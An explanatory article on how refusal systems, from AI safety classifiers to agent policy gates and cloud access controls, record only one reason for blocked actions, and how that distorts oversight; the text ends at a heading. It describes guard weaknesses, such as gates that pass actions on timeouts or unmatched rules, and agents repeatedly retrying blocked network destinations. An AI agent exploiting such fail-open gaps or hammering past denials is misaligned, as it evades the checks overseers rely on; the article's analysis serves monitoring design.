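# Information lost when refusal systems report only one reason for blocking an action

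## How a refusal with several causes comes to be reported with one

A refusal system is anything that can stop a request or an action. Examples include an AI model that declines a question, a classifier (a program that sorts content into categories such as harmful and harmless), a policy engine that tests each action against written rules, and a human moderator who removes posts. When an action breaks several rules at once, many refusal systems report only one of them.

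Suppose a company pays its bills with an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks. The agent tries to send $4,800 to a supplier, but the supplier isn't on the company's list of approved recipients, the amount is above the agent's limit of $1,000 per payment, and nobody has given the sign-off the company requires for every supplier payment. The payment software refuses the payment and logs only one reason, "recipient not approved".

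A bookkeeper who reads that entry will probably add the supplier to the list and have the agent try again. The second attempt fails because the amount is over the limit. Someone raises the limit, and the third attempt fails because nobody has signed off. The retries waste an afternoon. It's worse if a reviewer later searches the log for agents that tried to exceed their limits, doesn't find the first attempt, and concludes that this agent never tried to overspend until someone told it to retry.

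The example is invented, but payment companies sell products with checks like these. Ripple's policy engine for digital-asset wallets checks whether the amount is within the policy's limit and whether the policy permits both the destination and the person or program that started the transaction. Circle, which provides wallets for AI agents, supports lists of allowed recipients and spending limits per transaction, day, week and month. Each of those limits must be at least as large as the one before it, so a single payment above the monthly limit exceeds all four. When rules overlap like this, an action can fail several checks without any unusual misbehavior.

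### The terms, applied to the payment

A *check* is one rule or classifier that can cause a refusal on its own. The payment failed three. Four terms separate what happened from what the software reported:

| Term | Meaning | In the $4,800 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Full set of reasons | Every check that the refused action fails, reported or not | Unapproved recipient, amount over the limit, missing sign-off |
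| Recorded reason | The reason in the log | Unapproved recipient |
| Stated reason | The reason the person or agent receives | Perhaps the same, perhaps just "payment declined" |
| Sole reason | The only failed check, so that without it the action would have gone through | None |

The bookkeeper assumed the recorded reason was the only one. It would have been the only reason for refusing a $200 payment to the same supplier that had a manager's signature, and the log entry for that refusal would have looked identical.

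A refusal is *overdetermined* when two or more failed checks would each have been enough to cause it. A failed check is *masked* when it goes unrecorded because the software reports a different failure, as happened with the limit and the sign-off. The resulting record is incomplete but true. A *misattributed refusal* is recorded with the wrong reason, as when the log shows that the recipient was not on the list, although the supplier was on it. The refusal may still have been right, since the payment was over the limit.

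The last term is the *faithful reason*, a stated reason that influenced the decision to refuse. In a simple rule engine, the line of code that stops the payment can also write the log entry, so the logged reason is unlikely to differ from the actual one. But a language model that writes its own refusal might decline a payment because of the amount and then state, correctly, that the supplier is unapproved. That reason would be unfaithful because it did not influence the decision.

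Overseers count recorded reasons to learn what their agents attempt, and investigators use them to reconstruct what led to an incident. Developers train models on refusals and their labels. People who appeal, some of whom have a legal right to reasons for a moderation decision, can only argue against the reason they received.

### Three routes to a single reason

*Stop-at-first evaluation* means running checks in order and stopping at the first that fails. It saves work and is enough when only a yes or no is needed. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a website firewall that works this way. According to AWS's *Log fields for protection pack (web ACL) traffic*, the firewall stops inspecting a web request at the first matching rule whose action ends the inspection, such as a block. AWS warns that the request "might contain other threats" besides the one logged. The log separately lists matching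 rules that let inspection continue, but rules after the block never run, so they can't appear in that list. Some policy gates for AI agents also return the first rejection.

The order of the checks usually makes no difference to the decision, but it can determine which rule the system reports as the reason. In the wallet policies of Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, any matching reject rule rejects the operation, wherever it is in the list. If two reject rules match, the first one applies. Moving a rule up or down would therefore leave every refusal in place but could change how many refusals are counted under each rule.

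A reader who knows the order of the checks can recover some of the lost information. Three checks can fail in seven different combinations, but a one-reason log has only three possible entries. If the software tests the recipient first, "recipient not approved" is compatible with four of the seven, because each of the other two checks could pass or fail. If it tests the recipient last, the same entry means that the amount and the sign-off passed, so the recipient is the only reason. In general, with *n* checks in a fixed order, a refusal at check *k* means that the first *k* − 1 checks passed and leaves 2^(*n*−*k*) possible sets of reasons. If the reader doesn't know the order, every recorded reason is compatible with 2^(*n*−1) sets.

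Another kind of system runs all its checks and then picks the most severe failure. Microsoft's Purview includes data loss prevention, which stops sensitive documents from leaving an organization. Microsoft's *Data Loss Prevention policy reference* gives the example of a document that matches four rules. The first only notifies the user, the second restricts access but allows an override, the third restricts access without an override, and the fourth restricts access. Purview enforces the third because it has the highest priority among the most restrictive rules, but it writes all four matches to the audit log. A system of this kind already has every result when it chooses which rule to enforce, so it can record the others instead of discarding them.

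For email in Exchange, Microsoft's mail service, Purview treats some actions as halting. Restricting access to a message is one of them, and once a rule triggers it, Purview processes no further rules or policies. Purview records every match for documents, so an auditor who expects the same for email would misread the email logs.

Finally, a refusal with several causes may be reported with one because the record has a single field that holds one reason, however many checks ran. A sample record from Stripe, the payments company, describes a declined card authorization for $3.82. Its "reason" field contains "verification_failed" and the accompanying message is empty. Separate verification results in the record show that the card's security code did not match, the expiry date matched, and the cardholder had provided no address. These results add some of the detail missing from the reason field,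 but they cover only verification, so they wouldn't show that a card had also hit a spending limit.

These routes can be hard to tell apart from the outside, since each may leave a single value in a log. A system that stops at the first refusal never computes the other results, so finding them means running the remaining checks on the same action. A system that picks the most severe reason does compute other results, but they exist only briefly. The logged value could come from either process, so it matters whether a vendor documents how its product chooses that value. AWS, Anthropic and Google each document the format of their refusals in detail, but they document the choice of reason much less well.

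### AWS: one policy type per message

AWS customers control access by writing policies, and several types of policy can apply to one request. A policy can attach to a user, to the resource the user wants, to a whole organization, or to a temporary session. A request is explicitly denied when a policy forbids the action, and implicitly denied when no policy forbids or allows it.

An AWS access denied error message includes the type of policy that blocked the request. In one example from *Troubleshoot access denied error messages*, a user can't list some code repositories "because no service control policy allows" the action. (A service control policy sets the outer limits for the accounts in an organization.) The message includes only one policy type even if several deny the request, and if several policies of the same type deny it, the message doesn't give the number that AWS evaluated. AWS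 therefore tells customers to review all the policies that apply, in addition to the one in the message.

That guide doesn't explain how AWS picks the type to name, but AWS's description of how it reaches a decision gives a hint. AWS (2025) says the software first checks all the applicable policies for an explicit denial, and one is enough to block the request. If it finds none, it goes through the policy types in stages, with organization-level policies before those attached to the user, and most stages can end in a final denial if the necessary permission is missing. If the messages follow that order, John's message doesn't show whether his own user policies would have let him in. His administrator could fix the service control policy, and John could then get a new error. That is a natural reading of the evaluation order, but AWS doesn't confirm that the messages follow it.

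On 21 January 2026, AWS (2026) announced that its denial messages would include the identifier of the policy responsible, for five policy types and for requests within one account or organization. Previously, a customer with a dozen policies of one type had to search through them. The change helps with explicit denials, where a particular statement forbids the request, and AWS is extending it gradually across its services. The recorded reason is now more precise but no more complete, so a customer who sees one policy identifier still can't conclude that removing that policy's prohibition would let the request through.

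### The Claude API: one category, or plain text

Developers reach Anthropic's Claude models through an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests and receive answers. Recent Claude models come with safety classifiers that can decline a request before the answer starts or cut it off partway. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* sets out what the developer then receives: a marker that the response ended in a refusal, one category, and one explanation. There are five named categories:

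- "cyber", for requests that could enable harm such as malware
- "bio", for biological harm
- "frontier_llm", for help in developing competing AI models
- "reasoning_extraction", for requests that the model reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer
- "general_harms", for usage-policy areas outside the other four

When a refusal fits no named category, the category and explanation are both empty. In the published sample, the explanation adds little, because it contains the phrase "could enable cyber harm" and the category is already "cyber". Anthropic also warns that the explanation's wording isn't stable, so developers shouldn't base log analysis on it.

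A request about breaking into the control software of a biology laboratory could belong under both "cyber" and "bio". The choice affects billing, because Anthropic charges for a refusal that arrives before any output if its category is "bio", "frontier_llm" or "reasoning_extraction", where it measures few false alarms, but not if it is "cyber". The category also determines which other Claude model, if any, Anthropic recommends for a retry, and the API can make that retry automatically. Yet Anthropic gives no rule for choosing a category when several apply, and doesn't explain whether one classifier's decision stops the others. Retries can also hide reasons, because when a developer lists several fallback models and all of them decline, the response is the last model's refusal.

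Some evidence suggests that more than one category can trigger the same refusal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, maintains an evaluation tool called Inspect. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes the tool's refusal record as having both a single category and a list for "all triggering categories". Anthropic's description of the response contains no such list. A testing tool can include this list even if the API never returns two categories, so anyone who needs to know would need to check the raw responses.

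The two organizations also disagree about whether the API reports the category of a declined attempt once a fallback model has answered. UK AISI says it doesn't, but Anthropic's own sample response includes the category in a block that marks the handoff between models. One of the descriptions may be out of date. If UK AISI is right, an auditor has no reason for those refusals, rather than one.

This applies only to refusals by classifiers. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes them from input that fails validation, which produces an error code, and from refusals the model writes itself, which arrive as standard text. A model-written refusal of the $4,800 payment might mention all three problems, mention only one, or offer a vague apology, but it would carry no category. Software that collects only the structured refusal details will therefore miss it, and software that checks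 only for errors will also miss classifier refusals, because the API returns those as successful responses.

### Gemini: one block reason beside a list of ratings

As documented, Google's Gemini models have the most informative format of the three. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* describes the reply to a standard request for text. If Google blocks the prompt, the reply has a field for a single block reason and a list of safety ratings, one per harm category. Each rating has its own flag for whether Google blocked the content because of that rating. A blocked answer has a similar structure, with a single "finish reason" in place of the block reason. The format allows two categories to carry the flag at once.

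Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* includes a sample in which the finish reason for a blocked answer is just "SAFETY", but the ratings beneath it show which category caused the block. Dangerous content has a probability score of 0.95 and is marked as blocked, while hate speech, harassment and sexually explicit content score between 0.11 and 0.23 and aren't flagged. Dangerous content is therefore the only reason among those four categories. The full set of reasons, however, depends on the customer's settings. The hate speech rating has a low severity, which is enough to block an answer at the strictest threshold under Google's default method. If the customer had chosen that threshold for hate speech, there would have been two reasons to block the same answer.

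The ratings cover only the harm categories. Google also blocks answers for sensitive personal information, for reciting existing sources, and for terms on a blocklist, but it reports these only as alternative values of the single finish reason. An answer that was both dangerous and full of personal data would get only one of these values, and Google doesn't document which. Some codes are also broad. For prompts, "OTHER" may mean that the prompt is in an unsupported language or that it contains "other harmful content", which an overseer would want to distinguish.

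The list of codes for a blocked prompt varies between documents. The filter guide lists three, the response reference lists eight, and Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API*, last updated on 5 November 2026, lists seven. Software that reads these logs should handle codes from all three lists.

In practice the ratings are often absent. Google Cloud turns the adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, and a filter that is off returns no ratings. Google's sample of a blocked prompt includes a block reason but no ratings. Developers can also call Gemini through the Interactions API, where a block produces an error with one code and one message, according to Google's *Safety settings*. The code "safety" applies whether the prompt or the answer was blocked, and the sample message cites "safety violations (harmful content)" without naming a category. If a prompt is an attempted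 jailbreak (an attempt to get around the safety filters) and also contains a term on the blocklist, the error can carry only one of the two codes, and Google doesn't specify which takes precedence.

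## Estimating what a one-reason log hides

How much a one-reason log hides depends on how often checks fail together, which the log doesn't record. An invented example helps because it includes every reason for each refusal.

Suppose the company with the $4,800 payment lets many agents pay suppliers, and its software refuses 1,000 payments in one month. Check A is the list of approved recipients, check B is the spending limit and check C is the sign-off. The table shows how many payments fail each combination of checks, and the reason logged under stop-at-first evaluation when the checks run in two different orders.

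| Failed checks | Payments | Log entry, order A, B, C | Log entry, order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 300 | A | A |
| B only | 150 | B | B |
| C only | 50 | C | C |
| A and B | 250 | A | B |
| A and C | 100 | A | C |
| B and C | 50 | B | C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A | C |

Half of the refusals have only one reason, and the other half have more than one. In total, 750 payments fail A, 550 fail B and 300 fail C.

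If the software runs A, then B, then C, the log contains 750 refusals under A, 200 under B and 50 under C. If it runs them in the reverse order, the log contains 300 under A, 400 under B and 300 under C. The refusals are the same in both cases, but a manager reading the first log would worry about unapproved recipients and ignore the sign-offs, and would start with the spending limit after reading the second.

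The check that runs first gets an entry for every payment that fails it, so A has 750 entries in the A-first log. The check that runs last gets an entry only when it is the only check the payment fails, so A drops to 300 in the C-first log. A check in the middle gets a count between what it would get running first and running last. Two counts from the same log measure different things, so ranking the checks by their counts doesn't make much sense.

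### Three ways to misread the counts

Dropping the recipient list would release 300 of the 750 payments refused under A, not all 750 as a manager reading the log might expect. The other 450 also fail B or C. B would stop 350 of them and C would stop the remaining 100.

The effects of removing checks aren't additive. Removing only check A releases 300 payments and removing only check B releases 150, but removing both releases 700, because another 250 payments fail both checks and no others. Someone who tests each removal separately would conclude that neither releases many payments.

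Trends are just as easy to misread. Suppose the rules stay the same, but the agents learn to pay only approved recipients, and next month's payments are otherwise identical. Nobody fails A any more. Logged refusals under B rise from 200 to 550, and an overseer with a chart of monthly counts would see attempts to overspend nearly triple. In fact 550 payments exceeded the limit in both months. The fall in total refusals from 1,000 to 700 is a clue, but a chart of B alone wouldn't include it. The same thing happens in reverse when a company adds a new check at the front of the order. Every count behind it can fall without any change in behavior. (A classifier that learns from these labels would learn the artifact too.)

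The log also can't show that 500 refusals had a sole reason. Even a reader who knows the order of the rules can be certain of a sole reason only for the 50 entries under C, since any of the other 950 could have masked failures. The number of refusals with a sole reason could therefore be anything from 50 to 1,000, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know which rule is costing the company business.

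### Bounds on the missing counts

Suppose that at a different company, 750 payments fail only A, 200 fail only B and 50 fail only C. Its A-first log would also show 750, 200 and 50. A longer log wouldn't distinguish the two companies, since a million entries in the same proportions would fit both equally well.

The log does give a range for the number of payments that fail each check. At least 200 payments fail B, because the log has that many entries under B. The 50 payments under C passed B. The 750 under A never reached B, so anywhere from none to all of them might fail it. The number of B failures is therefore between 200 and 950. For C, the range is 50 to 1,000. In general, if *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on are the logged counts in the order the checks run, the number of actions that fail check *k* is between *n*ₖ and *n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ. The count for the first check is exact, and the range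 gets wider for each later check.

Entropy, a measure from information theory, expresses the loss as a single number. It is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify an outcome, calculated as −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each outcome's share. The seven combinations in the example have an entropy of about 2.53 bits. The A-first log keeps 0.99 bits, so it loses about 61% of the information in the full sets. The C-first log keeps 1.57 bits. Running the most commonly failed check first is often efficient, but here it produces the less informative log.

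Counting each check's failures separately would be better than logging a single reason, but would still hide some of the overlap. From the totals of 750, 550 and 300, an analyst could work out that between 300 and 550 payments fail both A and B (the true number is 350), and that between 400 and 700 fail only one check. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes early work on this kind of problem by the probability theorist Fréchet, who in 1951 studied what separate totals imply about a joint distribution. An analyst can find the exact overlap only if the software saves the set of failed checks for each action.

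Half of the refusals in the example are overdetermined, and real systems can have more overlap. *A Policy Profile for Croissant* (2026), which treats refusal as a property of the requested dataset, compares two gates on the same requests. One gate enforces the policy of the caller (whoever requests the data), and the other enforces the dataset's policy. The caller's gate alone refused 12 requests (6.5%) and the dataset's gate alone refused 23 (12.5%), which implies 184 requests in total. The caller's gate permitted 35 requests, including the 23 that the dataset's gate refused, so both gates permitted 12. Both therefore refused the remaining 137, or 80% of all refusals. If evaluation stopped at the first refusal and the caller's gate ran first, the log would have 149 refusals for the caller's gate and 23 for the dataset's. With the order reversed, it would have 12 and 160. The 80% depends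 on which requests the researchers chose, so it isn't an estimate for other systems.

Some researchers choose which reason to report by a rule set in advance. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) tests a gate that uses "tickets" to select which of the host system's permissions an AI agent may use. The gate logged the same reason whether the host had never granted the permission or the ticket hadn't selected it, so the researchers recomputed the reason for each refusal. Of 1,473 refused requests, they classed 798 as outside the host's grant and 675 as breaking a ticket rule. When several obligations denied one request, a fixed procedure chose the primary rule. Anyone with the same records can reproduce these counts, but each request is counted in only one of the two groups, so the counts don't show how many of the 798 would also have broken a ticket rule.

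### The same problem in competing risks

Statisticians who study mortality have worked on a version of this problem for decades. A person may be at risk from heart disease, cancer and accidents, which statisticians call competing risks. If one of them kills the person, we cannot observe when the others would have.

In *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, Tsiatis (1975) gives each cause of death a "potential survival time", the age at which the person would die if that cause were the only one. Researchers observe only the shortest of these times and its cause. In a refusal log, a check's position in the order corresponds to age, and the log shows only the first check that failed.

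Tsiatis proved that the observed data always fit infinitely many joint distributions of the potential survival times, even if the researcher has the exact probabilities and not just estimates from a sample. These distributions always include one in which the causes are independent. So a good fit from a model that assumes independence is no evidence that the causes are independent.

An auditor could easily make this mistake with the payments. Suppose the agents also made 9,000 payments that passed every check, for 10,000 in total. Of the 9,250 payments that passed A, 200 failed B, which is 2.16%. If the auditor assumes that payments to unapproved recipients exceed the limit at the same rate, the estimate is 216 B failures overall, but the true number is 550. The same assumption for C gives an estimate of 55, when the true number is 300. These estimates are too low even though the auditor's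 model reproduces the logged counts of 750, 200 and 50 exactly. In the example, an agent that breaks one rule is much more likely to break another, and the log doesn't show this.

The error can be large in the mortality setting too. In Tsiatis's example with two causes of death, the probability of surviving the first past age *t*₁ and the second past age *t*₂ is exp(−λ*t*₁ − μ*t*₂ − δ*t*₁*t*₂). The δ term makes the causes dependent. If only the first cause existed, the chance of surviving past age *t* would be exp(−λ*t*). The usual calculation, which assumes independence, gives exp(−λ*t* − δ*t*²/2). With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, the true chance of surviving past age 10 (in arbitrary units) is 37%, but the calculated chance is 14%.

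Without an assumption about how the causes relate, researchers can only calculate bounds. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* credits Peterson with starting this work for competing risks in 1976. Peterson's bounds follow the same logic as the range for B. The lower bound counts only the deaths known to come from a cause, and the upper bound adds everyone another cause removed earlier. According to *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (2025), these are the best bounds that the observed data alone can provide.

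More recent statistical work hasn't removed the difficulty. In *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks*, Shih, Lo and Wilke (2026) describe the bounds as wide and uninformative, and point out that the data can't test any restriction that would identify the model. But if two measured factors affect one risk and not the other, they can identify the ratio of the factors' effects on that risk. By analogy, an auditor might learn that one feature of a payment matters twice as much as another for breaching the limit, without learning how many payments breach it.

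The mistake about removing check A is similar to one in public health. Cancer accounted for about 18% of American deaths when Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make if Cancer Were Eradicated?*, asked what a cure would achieve. Deaths would fall by nearly 18% at first, but the survivors would later die of heart disease and other causes. Keyfitz calculated that life expectancy for American men, at 1964 death rates, would rise by 2.265 years, or about 3%. That figure assumes that causes of death are independent. The gain is smaller if the people saved by a cure are more prone to other diseases than average. With payments, the next cause takes effect immediately because a payment that no longer fails A goes straight to B.

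### Death certificates with more than one cause

Official mortality statistics have long partly addressed this problem by recording several causes. In the United States, according to the National Center for Health Statistics, each death certificate contains a single underlying cause and up to twenty additional ones. The underlying cause is the condition that started the sequence of events leading to death. Many published tables use only that cause, so researchers can measure how much information the tables omit by comparing them with the full records.

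Death statistics that use only the underlying cause leave out nearly 70% of the recorded conditions in the United States and nearly 74% in Czechia, as *Are contributory causes of death in part 2 of the death certificate* (Ukolova, 2025) shows. The Australian figures are similar. In *What Do Australians Die from?*, Bishop, Sheehan and Gourley (2025) counted 605,878 causes on the certificates of 183,131 people whose deaths Australia registered in 2023. Keeping one cause per death would preserve about 30% of them. Coronary heart disease was the underlying cause of 9.2% of deaths but appeared on the certificates for 19.2%.

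A one-reason log hides some reasons more than others, and this unevenness matters more than the total loss. In 2022, diabetes contributed to four times as many Australian deaths as the underlying-cause count includes, and dementia to twice as many, according to *What most commonly causes death in Australia?* by the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. Hypertension contributed to 12% of deaths but wasn't among the leading underlying causes. A health department that used only the underlying cause would overlook hypertension, much as the manager with the A-first log would overlook missing sign-offs.

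Underlying causes are more meaningful than stop-at-first reasons, which only record the check that happened to fail first. Software chooses underlying causes with standard tables of how diseases lead to one another, so the choice has a medical basis and countries can compare their results. Ukolova also discusses an alternative to the competing-risks picture. In this alternative, diseases interact and their combination determines when someone dies. Refusals from separate checks fit the competing-risks picture better, because each failed check would be enough alone to block the action. A risk score that adds up several weak signals would be closer to the picture of interacting diseases.

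When a record lists several causes, their number depends partly on how thoroughly they are recorded. AIHW's *How many deaths and how many causes?* reports that Australian deaths in 2023 had 3.3 recorded causes on average, up from 3.1 in 2015, and that 79% had more than one. Sicker patients may explain part of the rise, but the number also depends on who fills in the certificate, what medical records they can see, and how much time and technology they have. Deaths from external causes such as accidents have 5.4 recorded causes on average, partly because coroners usually investigate them in detail. Similarly, if a company adds checks or starts recording more of them, its agents will probably seem worse behaved even if they act the same.

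### Running every check on a random sample

Unlike Tsiatis's problem, which involves deaths that can't be rerun, the refusal problem is solvable because a company can rerun a refused payment through its checks without sending the money. The auditor picks refusals at random, runs every check on each one and saves all the failures. The sample can leave out payments that went through, since those passed every check. If the system already evaluates every check, the auditor doesn't need a sample.

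A fairly small sample is enough for the main questions. The 95% margin of error for a share *p* in a sample of *n* cases is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). In the example, half of the refusals have a sole reason. With 200 cases the margin is 6.9 percentage points, so the auditor's estimate would normally fall between 43% and 57%, or 430 and 570 refusals. From the log alone, the auditor could only place the number between 50 and 1,000. For the share of payments that removing A would release (30%), the margin is 6.4 points.

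A sample of 200 cases gives about the same margins for a million refusals as for a thousand, though when the sample is a fifth of the whole log, as here, the 6.9 points shrink to about 6.2. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. Rare combinations are harder to estimate precisely. Only 5% of the payments fail B and C together, so the auditor would expect about ten of them in the sample, and the estimate would have a margin of three points either way. A combination that never appears in the 200 cases could still make up about 1.5% of refusals.

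The auditor can use the log to make the sample more efficient. The 50 payments logged under C need no rerun because they have already passed A and B. To estimate the number of B failures, the auditor can draw all 200 cases from the payments logged under A, whose result on B is unknown. This reduces the margin from 69 payments to 52.

A rerun has to use the information that applied at the time of the refusal. If someone has since approved the supplier, check A will now pass and the auditor will wrongly record a sole reason. Spending limits change too, and *A Policy Profile for Croissant* warns that organizations often fail to keep the policy behind a decision in its original form. It's safest to select the sample as refusals happen and run the remaining checks immediately.

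If that is impractical, the software can instead shuffle the order of the checks for each payment. When a check runs first, its share of the refusals estimates how often it fails, and when it runs last, its share estimates how often it is the sole reason. In the example, the checks' shares when they run first are 75%, 55% and 30%, which add up to 160 failures per 100 refusals. The sole-reason shares add up to 50%, so 50 of those refusals have one failure each. The other 50 share the remaining 110 failures, so 40 must have two failures and 10 must have three. Simple algebra then gives all seven rows of the table. However, the estimates need plenty of refusals in each order, and the agents would receive less predictable reasons, which could change how they retry.

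### What counts as one refusal

Even with the full set of reasons for every refusal, the counts can be misleading if some agents keep retrying the same action. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 programming tasks, with three valid trials per task at each level of restriction. Under the strictest policy, the agents could reach only an approved list of internet domains, could write to only a few folders and had no administrator privileges. They got no warning about these limits and discovered them when an operation failed.

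Under that policy the researchers counted 5,800 blocked operations, and 90.5% of them were attempts to reach a forbidden network address. From this alone, a security team would probably conclude that its agents' problem is almost entirely network access. Other ways of counting give a more balanced picture:

| Counting unit | Network | Privilege | Filesystem | Network as a share of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
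| Blocked operations | 5,250 | 392 | 158 | 90.5% |
| Blocked operations without repeat attempts on the same destination | about 2,000 | 392 | 158 | about 78% |
| Trials with at least one block of that type | 500 | 283 | 158 | 53% |

The middle row follows from the researchers' estimate that 62% of the network denials were repeat attempts on a destination already blocked in the same trial. Trials with any network denials had 10.5 of them on average, and one had 171. The equivalent averages were 1.4 for privilege denials and exactly one for filesystem denials. But privilege denials occurred on more tasks than network denials did, 60 compared with 55.

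Retries are only part of the explanation, because agents also tried several different destinations in a typical trial. Some retries may have been automatic, since programs that install software packages often retry a failed download, and Davidovich and colleagues couldn't distinguish those retries from deliberate attempts. No repeat attempts followed errors that look final, such as a refusal to write to a read-only folder. The counts are minimums because the researchers used only the 2,051 of 3,204 trials that had complete records.

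The trial counts also overlap, since they add up to 941 but only 675 trials had any block. By the same arithmetic as for the payments, between 133 and 266 trials ran into more than one type of restriction. A log with one reason per trial would hide this overlap, and a log with one reason per operation would show it only to someone who grouped the entries by trial.

Other studies avoid some of the confusion by reporting counts in more than one unit. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a system that blocks customer-service agents from breaking company rules. It denied 93 tool calls across 68 trials in simulated airline work, and it denied 153 calls across 131 trials in simulated retail work. The largest category of denials, missing verification or consent, had 85 calls in 77 trials. One denied call can fall into several categories, so the category counts may add up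 to more than the number of denied calls.

A count of denials can be too coarse because one denial may block several commands. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) reports 64 denials over seven weeks for a coding agent barred from reading certain files. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands in one line and only one contained something forbidden. The software refused the whole line each time, including harmless steps such as listing a folder. There were therefore more blocked commands than denials, but also more blocked commands than violations. A retried command also counts as a new denial.

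The choice of unit also affects the random sample. If an auditor drew 200 cases from the 5,800 blocked operations in *Permission Denied*, about 181 would be network denials, and about 24 would come from a single task that accounts for 693 of the blocks. Repeated attempts on the same address will nearly always have the same full set of reasons, so they add little information, and the true margin of error would be well above 6.9 points. An auditor can avoid this by picking trials at random and then taking one blocked operation from each. That sample describes the typical trial rather than the typical log entry, so the auditor has to decide which one the question is about before drawing any cases.

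## Recording every failed check

A company that is still designing its payment software can save the result of every check, so it doesn't have to estimate what its log leaves out. It has to decide how many checks to run after one fails, how to mark each result, and whether to put one reason ahead of the others.

Four gates for AI agents, all documented in 2026, differ in which failed checks they record. A gate is software that inspects an agent's action before it takes effect. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes four short rule-checking programs placed between a customer-service agent and an airline's booking system. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) uses AI models and fixed rules to inspect the messages and tool calls of one or more agents. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses policies written in Lean, a language in which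 a computer can check proofs. *RuntimeTickets* inspects what an agent sends over the network while using third-party add-ons.

| Gate | Checks it runs on a refused action | If a check can't finish | Reason it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Stops at the first rejection | Logs the error and lets the call through | The first rejecting program's |
| Kachuee and colleagues | All that apply, at the same time | Records a timeout and lets the event through | The most restrictive verdict's, with ties joined |
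| Sankar and colleagues | All that apply | Refuses | Every failed rule |
| *RuntimeTickets* | All, unless no permission covers the action | Holds the action back | One, chosen by a counterfactual test |

### How many checks to run

Running every check adds little work when most payments go through, because an approved payment has to pass all of them anyway. In the earlier example, the software refuses 1,000 of 10,000 payments. Stop-at-first evaluation runs 27,000 checks on the 9,000 approved payments and 1,300 on the refused ones, of which 750 stop after one check, 200 after two and 50 after three. Running every check on every payment takes 30,000 checks, which is 6% more. The extra work would matter for a system that refuses most of what it receives, such as one under attack, because full evaluation runs 2.3 times as many checks on the refused payments in this example.

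The delay from running every check depends on the slowest one. Suppose the recipient and limit checks take 2 milliseconds each, but the sign-off check takes 800 because a language model has to read an email thread. A system that stops at the first failed check can refuse the $4,800 payment after 2 milliseconds. Running all three checks takes 804 milliseconds in sequence or 800 in parallel. Payments that pass every check take about 800 milliseconds in all three designs, so only refusals get slower.

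Simple rules can be fast enough that the time spent evaluating all of them doesn't matter. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) reports timings for Oathpost, Shaw's own system, which evaluates every rule with two separate engines and writes an audit record before it answers. With the check inside the agent's own program, the median time on a laptop was 39.2 milliseconds for allowed calls and 39.8 for denied ones. Stopping at the first failed check would normally make denials faster, so the near-equal times are consistent with full evaluation.

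Checks that call a model use more resources, so MAS-Guard skips those that don't apply to an event and first tests whether one agent is allowed to message another. If it isn't, MAS-Guard blocks the message without running the other checks, so the record doesn't show whether the message's content would also have failed.

The third option is to refuse at the first failure and finish the other checks afterwards. The agent gets its answer after 2 milliseconds and the log records every reason, though the company still pays for the computation. Like any rerun, the later checks need the facts from the moment of refusal. Saving those facts can work, as it did for two of the gates. Sankar and colleagues replayed the saved history of every guarded episode on one benchmark and reproduced all 7,720 decisions. *RuntimeTickets* did the same for 3,009 decisions.

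Some checks can't be done afterward, though. When Sankar and colleagues replayed episodes that had run without a guard, they couldn't test whether the customer had consented, because nobody had collected that evidence. They found only 13 authorization failures in 1,390 episodes and treated that count as a minimum. With the guard running, they recorded 572 in 2,780 episodes.

A check that runs after the refusal also mustn't change anything. In Oathpost, three of the four places that can stop an action use a request that returns a decision and also uses up a human approval if the action needs one. If the payment company's sign-off check worked like that, running it after a refusal could waste a manager's one-time approval. The programs in *Reason Less, Verify More* only read data, so they are safe to run at any point.

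The payment software should probably run the two quick checks together and, if either fails, finish the sign-off check in the background.

### Four results for each check

The log should record each check as passed, failed, not run or errored. If it lists only failures, readers can't tell the other three results apart and will tend to assume that any check missing from the list passed. This mistake led the reviewer to think that the agent behind the $4,800 payment had never tried to overspend.

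A record that marks a check "not run" should also give the reason. An earlier failure may have ended the evaluation, the rule may not cover this kind of action, or the software may have lacked the information it needed. Shaw found a case in which the last two looked the same. Oathpost marks each rule as pass, fail or not applicable. If a policy restricts which network destinations an agent may contact, but the request doesn't include a destination, Oathpost marks the restriction "not applicable" and allows the call. The record does show that the rule didn't apply. But if an operator sets up a list of permitted destinations behind a gateway that never passes destinations on, the list has no effect and every call looks compliant.

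An error can also cause a check to pass. Suppose a rule allows a payment if the supplier is *not* on a fraud list, and the list fails to load. Software that treats a failed lookup as "false" will process the supplier as not listed and approve the payment. LeanGuard therefore keeps errors separate from false answers, and allows an action only if every relevant part of the policy evaluates without error.

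A system that refuses on every error also stops calls because of software faults. Of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped on a customer-service benchmark, 72 (4%) were stopped because of faults in the software that connects it to the benchmark, most likely all from how that software handled the precision of prices. Without a separate code for errors in the log, these would look like the agents' mistakes. Reddy and colleagues instead let calls through on errors so that bugs in their programs wouldn't block good calls, and accepted that a broken program stops nothing. Either policy is defensible if the log marks the error.

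In the experiments with MAS-Guard, the system-level checks had 45 seconds to finish. If time runs out, the software cancels the unfinished checks, records the timeout and lets the event pass. Kachuee and colleagues don't specify what happens if one check has already voted to block by then, so a designer copying the approach would have to decide.

*RuntimeTickets* neither approves nor denies an action when information is missing. If an agent tries to send a file over an encrypted connection, the gate can't inspect the contents, so it marks that check "unknown" and holds the file back. This is effectively a refusal unless the operator resolves the check, but the gate doesn't record the agent as having sent the wrong file.

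### Choosing a primary reason

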